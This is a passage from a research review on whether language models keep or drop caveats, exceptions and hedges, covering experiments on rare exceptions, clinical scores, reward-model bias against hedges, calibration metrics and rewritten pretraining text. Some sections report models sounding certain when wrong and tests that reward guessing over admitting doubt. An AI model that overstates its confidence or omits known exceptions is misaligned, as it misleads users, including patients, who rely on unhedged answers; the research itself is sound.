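The outcome depended heavily on how frequent the exceptions were. At 0.5% the networks hardly overgeneralized. At 0.01% the recurrent network and the transformer never learned the exceptions, and the convolutional network learned only some. The training set had about 85,000 commands, each with around five operations drawn from a set of ten, so an average operation occurred about 42,500 times. By this rough calculation, each exception had about forty examples at 0.1% and about four at 0.01%. Hupkes and colleagues warn that other training settings might change the results, and their networks were tiny by today's standards,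 so the exact threshold may not hold for a modern language model.

### Exceptions that no text states

A network can also learn an exception that no sentence states. English speakers accept "The vacation lasted five days" and reject "Five days was lasted by the vacation", though few have been told that "last" has no passive. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, asked people to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100. For each verb they calculated how far the rating fell from active to passive. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, from scratch on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. They measured how far the probability the model gave the same sentences fell from active to passive.

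The two measures had a correlation of 0.709. Among verbs with similar meanings, the model also singled out the same ones as people did. "Resemble", for example, had a large fall for both, while "match" and "mirror" did not. OpenAI's own GPT-2 models were trained on about eighty times as many words, but their correlations were lower, between 0.385 and 0.659.

Some verbs almost never appeared in the passive in the training text, and a learner could infer from this that they can't be passive. Ordinary verbs such as "push" and "carry" appeared in the passive about once for every ten times in the active. "Last" appeared 5,666 times in the active, so at that rate it should have had more than 500 passives, but it had four. "Cost" had 7,706 actives and 19 passives. However, the ratio of actives to passives had a correlation of only 0.212 with the model's judgments, so the rarity of passives explains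 only part of the result. Leong and Linzen point out that a verb's meaning might affect both its use in the passive and its acceptability there.

This result supports the second view, since it shows a network learning fine-grained exceptions from ordinary text. It also makes the loss of caveats in condensed text more worrying. If a network can learn that a passive is wrong from its absence in the text, then training on thousands of sentences about tarvinol that never mention kidneys might teach it that there is no kidney exception.

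### Worked examples of a clinical score

The evidence closest to expert rules comes from intensive care, where doctors use the SOFA score to track organ failure. The score is the sum of 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, based on measurements such as the platelet count. Some patients need an exception. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2026) includes an example of a patient whose measurements give a total of 5. If the same patient also has lymphoma and chronic liver disease and is on dialysis, the exceptions raise the coagulation score from 0 to 4, the liver score from 0 to 2 and the kidney score from 0 to 4, for a total of 15.

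Staniek and colleagues took seven such exceptions from the medical literature, four of them for the kidneys. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 15,000 patient records, each with a worked calculation that applied any relevant exception. They compared it with models given only a prompt with the SOFA rules and one worked example. For the four organ systems with exceptions, the table shows the share of cases in which the organ score followed correctly from the information the model had set out.

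| Organ system | Llama 8B, prompted | Llama 70B, prompted | Qwen 27B, prompted | Llama 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.3% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 99.8% |
| Coagulation | 56.2% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.5% |
| Liver | 62.6% | 85.5% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Nervous system | 81.0% | 78.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

The drop in accuracy caused by the exceptions is clearest in the kidney scores. On data without exceptions, the large Llama model had derived 73.0% of these scores correctly, Qwen 82.9%, and the fine-tuned model 100%. With exceptions, the fine-tuned model's accuracy barely changed. Measured against the patients' records, it also got 97.9% of first-day total scores right, compared with 40.7% for the best prompted model.

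However, the comparison is little evidence of whether large models can follow exceptions. The prompts never stated the exceptions as rules, so a prompted model had to guess them from at most one demonstration, while the model it was compared with had 15,000 examples. Staniek and colleagues acknowledge this and leave explicit exception rules to future work. Prompts that spell out clinical rules are a separate test. Their result does show that a fairly small model can learn several exceptions alongside a complicated rule with almost no damage to either.

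In a second experiment, they tested whether the model had learned more than a list of codes. They randomly assigned diagnosis codes to patients, and each code raised one organ's score to its maximum. For the kidneys, the training data contained the codes N18.9 and N28, and the test added N19. Across five organ systems, about 900 of nearly 3,000 test cases contained a code absent from training. The model derived every total score correctly, whether or not the case included a new code.

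That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each new code began with the same letter as the training codes for its organ, so the model could have learned that "N" means kidneys. A total also counts as correctly derived if it follows from the organ scores the model wrote down, even when one of those scores is wrong. In the main experiment, the fine-tuned model reached 99.9% on first-day totals but 94.5% on coagulation. Accuracy on the individual organ scores for the new codes would be a more direct test.

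### Repeated examples and single sentences

A skeptic could accept these results but doubt that they apply to experts' caveats, because the networks mostly learned from repeated examples. Staniek's model had 15,000 worked scores, and Hupkes and colleagues' networks could go through the same training data up to 25 times. An expert may write "except in those with severe kidney disease" only once, deep in a discussion section.

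Supporters of the second view can partly answer the point about repetition. In the Rules-and-Facts model, each fact is a single example among thousands, and a network with enough capacity still stores it. But the mathematics applies to a network trained until it fits the data as well as the penalty allows, whereas a language model may see a given document only once or a few times in pretraining. The transformer never learned the exceptions at 0.01%, which shows that a network can fail to learn rare exceptions even over many passes. Supporters can reply that the text contained too few mentions and that a developer could add more. Experiments that vary the training text could show how many mentions a language model needs.

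The difference between an example and a statement is harder to dismiss. A worked example shows the model what to do with a particular patient, while a statement names a class whose members the model has to recognize later, such as the man of 60 whose kidneys filter at a rate of 18. None of these experiments trained a network on an exception stated in prose and then tested it on cases. A statement does have the advantage of covering the whole class at once, whereas examples leave the learner to guess where the exception ends.

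Developers could use both. Staniek and colleagues wrote a template that automatically turned patient records into worked calculations, and a similar program could generate thousands of invented patients from the kidney exception on a drug label. This would work only for exceptions that somebody has listed, and a badly written template could put the wrong boundary in thousands of training examples.

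It would also do little for other caveats. The labels in the Rules-and-Facts model are +1 or −1, with nothing in between for "probably", and a SOFA calculation has one right answer. A network could memorize the word "probably" in the tarvinol sentence, but these experiments don't test whether it would then be less sure of the claim. Scope limits are also hard to teach by example, because an invented patient can't show that researchers have never tested the drug in people over 75.

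## The view that models hold the caveat but do not say it

A model could learn the sentence "Tarvinol probably lowers the risk of stroke" word for word and still leave out "probably" when answering a user. According to the third view, most caveats disappear this way because post-training rewards answers that omit them. If so, developers could fix the problem by changing what they reward.

The case is strongest for hedges, and especially for hedges about the model's own doubts, such as "I'm not sure, but I think".

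### How raters and reward models treat doubt

In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If people slightly prefer answers without hedges, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher, and the chatbot can then learn to leave hedges out.

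In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers. Researchers call this verbalized confidence, whether the model uses a number or words. But the chatbots of 2023 rarely stated their confidence unprompted. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Without special instructions, at most about 5% of the answers included any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompts encouraged such expressions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

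To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. Base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and models trained on human preferences did the reverse. They also tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. It gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and doubtful ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. The test covered only these openings, so scores for whole answers might differ.

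In the human choices used to train that reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so the raters' bias against them was small. However, training a chatbot to maximize the reward model's score discourages hedging every time, which could turn that slight bias into a strong habit.

Newer reward models have the same bias, and it also affects complete answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer had the hedge,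 their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues largely corrected this without retraining. They measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and removed that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each reward model tended to prefer the plain version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it hadn't. This supports the third view because it suggests that a blanket penalty on hedges had been hiding a useful signal about doubt.

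These experiments are weak evidence about how reward models treat exceptions. "I'm not entirely sure" makes the speaker sound less competent, but "except in severe kidney disease" may make the speaker sound more competent, and a reward model might well favor it. The added length could still lower an answer's score. Several of the newer reward models penalized long answers, probably because their developers had trained them not to favor length and had overcorrected. But the long answers in that test averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the short ones, and an exception adds only a clause.

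### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also compare their models on public tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores an average of *p* points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still put "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

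The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so it should say that it doesn't know.

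This argument is about incentives and does not test new scoring rules. It also applies less directly to caveats than to refusals. A multiple-choice test doesn't let a model add a caveat, so a model that would have added the kidney exception and one that never learned it can pick the same option and get the same score. Such tests therefore give developers no reason to preserve caveats, while the raters' preferences may give them a reason to remove hedges.

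### Calibration and faithful calibration

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Faithful calibration compares how sure the model sounds with how often it gives the same answer. A model can be faithful but badly calibrated, for example if it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and sounds certain every time.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, set out how to measure faithfulness. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a statement of being true, judging only by its wording. In practice another language model usually estimates it. To measure confidence, researchers put the same question to the model several more times and count the share of new answers that don't contradict the statement. For an answer with *L* statements, faithfulness is

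F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes two sentences. The first, "Tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke", sounds completely certain, so its decisiveness is 1.0. Four of ten new answers contradict it, so the confidence is 0.6. The second, "It almost certainly has no effect on eyesight", has a decisiveness of 0.9. One of ten new answers contradicts it, so the confidence is 0.9. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2, so F = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

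F can be high for a model whose confidence is usually high, even if its wording never changes. If the model always sounds certain and its average confidence is 0.9, F is 0.9. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) therefore introduced the conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) score, which groups statements by confidence, averages F within each group, and gives every group equal weight. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a score of 1 means decisiveness matches confidence exactly, and 0 means it is reversed. For a model that always sounds certain, F in each group equals the confidence in that group, so the average across groups from 0 to 1 is 0.5.

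Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They say that any strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence scores 0.5, but under their formula some of these strategies score higher. A model that made every statement sound exactly half certain would be off by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75, although a reader would learn nothing from its hedges. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore poor, and a somewhat higher one does not by itself show that a model's hedges follow its doubts.

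### Whether hedges follow the model's doubts

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that the models it tested answered decisively however uncertain they were. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found that, when not asked to hedge, all the models scored close to 0.5 or lower, and their average decisiveness was near 1.0 even when they were very uncertain. The third view predicts this pattern, because the doubt shows up when researchers sample the model again but is missing from each answer.

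The results are less favorable to this view when models are asked to express doubt. In *MetaFaith*, asking models to hedge raised scores by up to 0.2, but how decisive they sounded was still only weakly related to how confident they were. They often hedged when they were confident and sounded certain when they weren't. If they were only holding back doubts they could express well, asking should have helped more.

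A model's hedges could also have their own meanings. It might use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, which would mislead people but still carry information. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such meanings in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences where it appeared, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

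Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error was larger for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a hedge that goes with a confidence of 0.6 on one topic may go with a very different confidence on another.

Models did better at keeping their hedges in the same order of confidence across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between the orderings was 0.86 when Liu and Cohan counted plain statements as a marker and 0.39 when they didn't. The correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but it didn't fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but often little from which hedge it uses. This is a problem for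 GRADE wording, where "probably" and "may" stand for different ratings.

Models appear to have trouble choosing the right words even when they are given the probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a set of predicted probabilities for an event, such as a flood or a drug reaction. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They mostly chose the same phrases when asked again, but the order of their phrases often contradicted the order of the numbers. They did worse on the certainty of the prediction, which is closer to what a GRADE hedge reports. Supplying the summary numbers directly didn't solve the problem. Six of the nine models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the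 group also included GPT-5.4.

Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that pretrained models have well-calibrated internal signals of uncertainty and that post-training degrades them. If so, a chatbot that sounds too sure may no longer have the reliable signals its base model had. They also say that base models rarely express uncertainty unprompted because they learn from authoritative internet text, which is closer to the first view. The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested did favor expressions of uncertainty, but under prompts designed to elicit statements about certainty.

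### Training models to express doubt

If rewards discourage hedging, different rewards should encourage it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested this by training a model to state a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

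q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it has a 60% chance and claims to be certain, it can expect 0.2, but if it says 0.6 it can expect 0.36.

Training reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers for which the model stated a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Guo and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and concluded that training had sharpened a signal of confidence that was already there, which is consistent with the third view.

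In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gave a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right was below about 57%. On one test set, confident factual errors without a marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers. The improvement was smaller in a comparison across six datasets, where the share of wrong answers that contained a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

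Both experiments reward agreement with the truth. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead trained mainly for faithful calibration. Their models write several answers to each question and put a confidence score after every sentence. The main reward depends on how well these scores match the consistency of the answers. Each model also predicts what share of its scores will match, and the accuracy of that prediction is

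Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer is more faithful than the average for its question, the training multiplies the credit for its faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose 80% of the scores in such an answer match. If the model predicted 70%, Z is 0.99 and the credit is multiplied by 1.99. If it predicted 20%, Z is 0.64 and the credit is multiplied by 1.64. The training therefore favors faithful answers whose faithfulness the model predicted accurately.

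Liu and colleagues measured the results with a refined version of the cMFG score that covers only the range of confidence the model uses. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), that range is often narrow, so many of the groups in the usual score would be nearly empty. The table shows averages over ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
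|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt from *MetaFaith* | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on faithfully hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Larger commercial models did worse than the two trained ones, even with the *MetaFaith* prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, though both companies have since released newer models. The full method also preserved accuracy and worked at both low and high confidence, so uniform hedging is unlikely to explain the result. Training used only 2,000 questions from a single dataset.

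In the last two rows of the table, the small models had learned to report their uncertainty as numerical scores. Liu and colleagues then had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite each answer with hedges to match its score, and the results were almost as good (0.82 and 0.83).

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also leave the wording to an editor model. Their system estimates how sure an answer sounds, corrects the estimate using past right and wrong answers, and retrieves hedges that fit the corrected value. It improved calibration by up to 58%. They also report gains in "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement with the truth rather than with the model's own confidence.

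Training for faithful calibration could lead a model to drop hedges that describe the evidence. Suppose a model has learned that the evidence for tarvinol is of moderate certainty, and generates "Tarvinol probably lowers the risk of stroke" in all ten answers. No answer contradicts another, so its confidence is 1.0. If the judge treats "probably" as the model's own doubt and gives the sentence a decisiveness of 0.7, F is 0.7. The model could raise F to 1.0 by deleting "probably". A developer who wants to preserve GRADE wording would need a judge that treats "the evidence is moderate" as part of the claim.

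### Disclaimers and exceptions in medical answers

Medical chatbots have become much less likely to warn users about their own limits. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025, three times each. They checked the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

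The fall is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The mental health answers accounted for about three fifths of all its disclaimers. On questions like those about tarvinol, there were almost no disclaimers for later models to drop. Models from the same year also differed widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%, so the developers' choices probably mattered a great deal. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which changes in training caused the fall.

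A disclaimer such as "I am an AI and not a doctor" applies equally to every drug and every patient, so it is also no substitute for an exception. Sharma and colleagues would count that sentence as a disclaimer, but not a warning about tarvinol and kidney disease. They also left out advice to consult a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's limits. A chatbot could therefore start mentioning more exceptions, or stop mentioning them, whether or not it keeps its disclaimers.

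A text can likewise contain more hedging phrases without telling the reader what is in doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 150 human essays with 75 by recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used what he calls performed hesitancy, phrases that sound uncertain without grounding the doubt in anything, at about twice the rate people did. The prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so the essays don't show how often they would do this unprompted.

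HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, offers a better way to look for specific caveats. It grades replies in health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, and one of its themes is responding under uncertainty. If the user hadn't mentioned kidney disease, a criterion that gives credit for warning about it would test whether the model raises the caveat unprompted. Researchers would have to look at the results for criteria that name an exception, because the total score for the theme could also reflect general caution.

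A missing hedge matters because users treat unhedged answers as certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginnings of answers to hard trivia questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed neither certainty nor doubt, about as often as when it began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's". When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. A patient who reads "Tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke", without a "probably", may assume that the evidence is strong.

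### Sure of the rule, unaware of the exception

The third view is weakest where a model has no doubt to report. Suppose a model never learned the exception for severe kidney disease and says in all ten answers about tarvinol that the drug lowers the risk of stroke. Its confidence, decisiveness and F are all 1.0, so the answer counts as perfectly faithful even though it is dangerous for some patients.

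The score can also miss an exception that the model partly knows. Suppose three of the ten answers add "except in severe kidney disease". A more detailed answer doesn't normally count as contradicting a less detailed one. In an example from Yona and colleagues, "August 4, 1961" agrees with "1961" as a date of birth. By the same standard, the three longer answers agree with the other seven, so confidence stays at 1.0 and the model gets a perfect score for an answer that leaves the exception out.

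Ordinary calibration has a similar limitation. If the tarvinol rule is right for 98% of patients, a model that recommends the drug to everyone with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about every patient to whom the exception applies. Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This model has no discrimination because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

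Poor discrimination also means that refusing to answer loses many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model got 25% of its answers wrong. To bring errors down to 5% by declining the questions it was least sure of, it had to give up 52% of its right answers. They recommend hedging instead, which keeps the right answers and warns the reader about the doubtful ones. But they accept that hedging can't help when the model is confident and wrong. They call these errors honest mistakes, and only more knowledge can fix them.

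Such mistakes are likely with rare exceptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that when facts follow no pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. Many exceptions do follow a pattern, but an arbitrary one that appears in a single trial report could be missing from the model before post-training begins.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the recall and mention tests on the same model before and after post-training. If the model can still recall the kidney exception but mentions it less often, post-training has changed its answers without removing the exception. If the base model couldn't recall the exception even with cues and several differently worded prompts, changing the rewards for hedging would be unlikely to make the model recall it.

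## Does training on text with few caveats remove the exceptions?

According to the first view, a model trained on text with fewer caveats will know fewer exceptions, while according to the second, it will keep an exception as long as enough texts state it. To find out which is right, researchers have to change the text and train again, which Thelwall did not do.

### What next-token prediction implies

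Suppose many texts state that tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke, and a share q of them add the kidney exception. If a model matches its training text perfectly and we sample from its probabilities, it will add the exception with probability q after stating the rule. Some systems instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely continuation. If the only options are to add the exception or to stop, such a system always adds the exception when q is above one half and never does when q is below.

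Now suppose a developer condenses every text and keeps each stated exception with probability s. The share falls from q to qs, then to qs² after a second round. The table uses the invented values q = 0.6 and s = 0.7. It also includes a temperature of 0.5, between plain sampling and greedy decoding, which squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

| Training text | Texts with the exception | Answers with it, plain sampling | Answers with it, temperature 0.5 | Answers with it, greedy decoding |
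|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Condensed once | 42% | 42% | 34% | 0% |
| Condensed twice | 29% | 29% | 15% | 0% |

The first round removes only three in ten exceptions from the text, but with greedy decoding the exception disappears from every answer.

This calculation assumes that the developer replaces every original with a condensed copy. If the developer keeps the originals and adds one condensed copy of each, the share is 51%, and greedy decoding still produces the exception. The calculation also assumes that every exception is equally likely to survive, although a rewriting model may well keep a deadly drug interaction more often than a mild one. Finally, it assumes that every text that states the exception words it the same way. If 35% of texts continue with "except in severe kidney disease", 25% continue with "but not in kidney failure", and 40% end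 there, greedy decoding omits the exception even though 60% of the texts state it.

The calculation also applies only to the mention test, where nobody asks about exceptions. When a user asks in which patients tarvinol fails, the relevant texts are those that discuss this question, and nearly all of them name kidney disease. Condensing hardly changes that share, but it reduces the number of such texts. If 10,000 texts state the rule, the number that include the exception falls from 6,000 to about 2,900 after two rounds, which is probably still enough to learn from. If only one trial report includes the exception, two rounds have a 51% chance of removing it.

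We should therefore expect models trained on condensed text to mention well-known exceptions less often unless asked about them, and to lose mainly the obscure ones entirely. The first two views disagree most about exceptions between these extremes, which might appear in a few dozen texts.

### How developers rewrite training text

The value of s depends on how developers make the text. For rewritten web text, they prompt a language model to rewrite each page and then train on the output. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compares twelve such prompts, which produce shorter or cleaner prose, or turn the page into an FAQ, a tutorial, a table or a mathematical word problem. The Distill prompt tells the model to keep factual details and supporting evidence, while the Summarize prompt gives no guidance on what to keep. Neither mentions exceptions or uncertainty.

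The format probably matters as much as the length. An FAQ about tarvinol might include the question "Who should not take it?", which would prepare a model well for a recall test. A word problem would more likely use the dose without mentioning the kidneys.

In most of the study's comparisons, using a rewriting model with more than about 1 billion parameters did not improve the training text. The researchers used SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens released with the study. They checked 1,000 word problems from SmolLM2 and from a similar-sized Qwen model. All of Qwen's had a complete solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety in SmolLM2's text, since 115 of Qwen's outputs began with the same words. A developer who chooses a rewriting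 model by these scores could therefore pick one that often leaves things out.

To make textbook-style data, a model writes new chapters instead of rewriting existing pages. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate version that covers more than 15,000 disciplines. For each discipline, software retrieves passages from existing training text and groups them into 40 clusters by topic. A model summarizes each cluster in one sentence, using the passages closest to the cluster's center, then plans a table of contents. Another model writes each section from ten source excerpts.

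An exception could easily drop out during the planning. The passages closest to the center of a cluster are the most typical ones, and a book doesn't have to use every cluster. In Tao and colleagues' example, a college textbook on neural networks draws on 26 of 35 clusters. However, the software produces up to 48 books per discipline and picks new excerpts each time, so one book may include what another omits.

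*It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, the dataset that comes closest to abstracts alone. Language models wrote all of it, starting from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They used every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the introductions of the next 40,000. If one of those introductions omits an exception, a model trained on SYNTH can learn it only through another article. A fifth of the training questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because the developers argue that the model would otherwise learn to answer everything confidently.

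### What the training studies measured

Rewriting web text usually improves a model's scores on standard tests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts of rewritten and original web text. Rewriting with Distill gave an average score of 13.17 over 12 tests, compared with 11.82 for the original text alone and 13.77 for DCLM, a stronger web dataset. Rewriting the text as tables gave 14.83, and rewriting it as word problems gave 15.31. When SmolLM2 did the rewriting, tables raised scores on a reading test by 18.72 points over DCLM, and FAQs raised scores on school science questions by 7.92.

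The model trained on tables did worse at everyday reasoning than the DCLM model, scoring 7.66 against 9.25 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an ordinary scene. Training on rewritten text alone also lowered the average, from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials. The study attributes the drop to the narrower range of language in rewritten text. Lost exceptions might also contribute, since everyday knowledge consists largely of rules that sometimes fail, but these results can't show whether they do, because HellaSwag doesn't separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones and none of the 12 tests scores caveats.

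Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss, or how badly they predict text outside their training data. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone gave no such speedup, and training on textbook-style text alone gave a notably higher loss.

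However, average loss is a poor way to detect missing exceptions. Suppose exceptions make up one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens doubles from 3 to 6. The average rises by only 0.003. The curves Kang and colleagues fitted to their results missed the measured values by 0.41%, or about 0.012 at a loss of 3. A model could become much worse at predicting exceptions without visibly changing these curves.

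Factual precision, like the automatic checks of abstracts against full papers, penalizes false statements but not omissions. *It's All Training* asked models what they knew about 500 Wikipedia subjects, split the answers into single facts and checked these against the articles. A SYNTH model with 600 million parameters got 79.3% of the checkable facts right, compared with 65.7% for a similar-sized Qwen model trained on over 200 times as much text. The study also trained two models of the same design on encyclopedia and PDF text. Even after extra training on conversations, they scored 11 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model on standard tests. However, SYNTH models lagged on tests of broad web knowledge.

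The study closest to expert rules is *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used 36 recent documents, split equally among computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports. Models rewrote each document as a textbook chapter, a blog post and an exchange on a question-and-answer site. Lee and colleagues call these rewrites auxiliary views and distinguish them from paraphrases, which change only the wording. They then continued training existing models on different combinations of these texts, always with the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining. In the last column, a number closer to zero means the model gave the exact words of the answer a higher probability.

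| Training text | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inferences, multiple choice | Exact wording of facts (log-probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

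The model that trained only on auxiliary views was best at choosing the right answer, even though these views contained the answers' exact words less often than the originals did. This suggests that a restatement can teach at least as much as its source. But of the four trained models, it was the worst at reproducing the original wording. That matters for hedges, because losing one word turns "probably reduces" into "reduces".

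The main results pool all the facts in a document, so a gain on the many facts that the views kept could hide a loss on the few that they dropped. Court opinions and medical cases contain many exceptions, so Lee and colleagues could check for this by scoring the exceptions separately, and by doing the same for the subset that every view omitted.

Splitting long documents could also matter for exceptions. Tao and colleagues trained one model on whole synthetic textbooks and another on the same sections as separate documents. The model trained on whole books scored 1.02 points higher on average across 28 tests of science, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. These tests don't measure caveats either. But if a textbook states a rule in chapter 1 and its exception in chapter 3, splitting the book puts them in separate documents, even though no text is deleted.

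### Facts that few texts state

Even without condensing, a model may fail to learn exceptions that appear in only a few texts. In Hupkes and colleagues' artificial language, the transformer never learned the rarest exceptions. Lee and colleagues review a study in which researchers inserted invented facts during pretraining. The model learned a little from each exposure and then partly forgot it. If an exception comes up too rarely, the model may therefore lose most of that gain before the next mention. At s = 0.7, two rounds of condensing would double the average gap between mentions.

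In the other, paraphrasing invented biographies raised the share of facts that a model memorized from 9.7% to 96.6%. So rewriting could also help a model learn a rare exception. Suppose a developer makes ten condensed versions of the only trial report that mentions kidney disease, and each keeps the exception with probability 0.7. The share of texts that state the exception falls from 100% to 70% on average, but the model can now learn it from seven texts instead of one. If the omissions were independent, the chance of losing the exception from all ten would be less than one in 100,000. In practice they won't be independent, because a rewriting model that drops a detail once as unimportant will probably drop it again.

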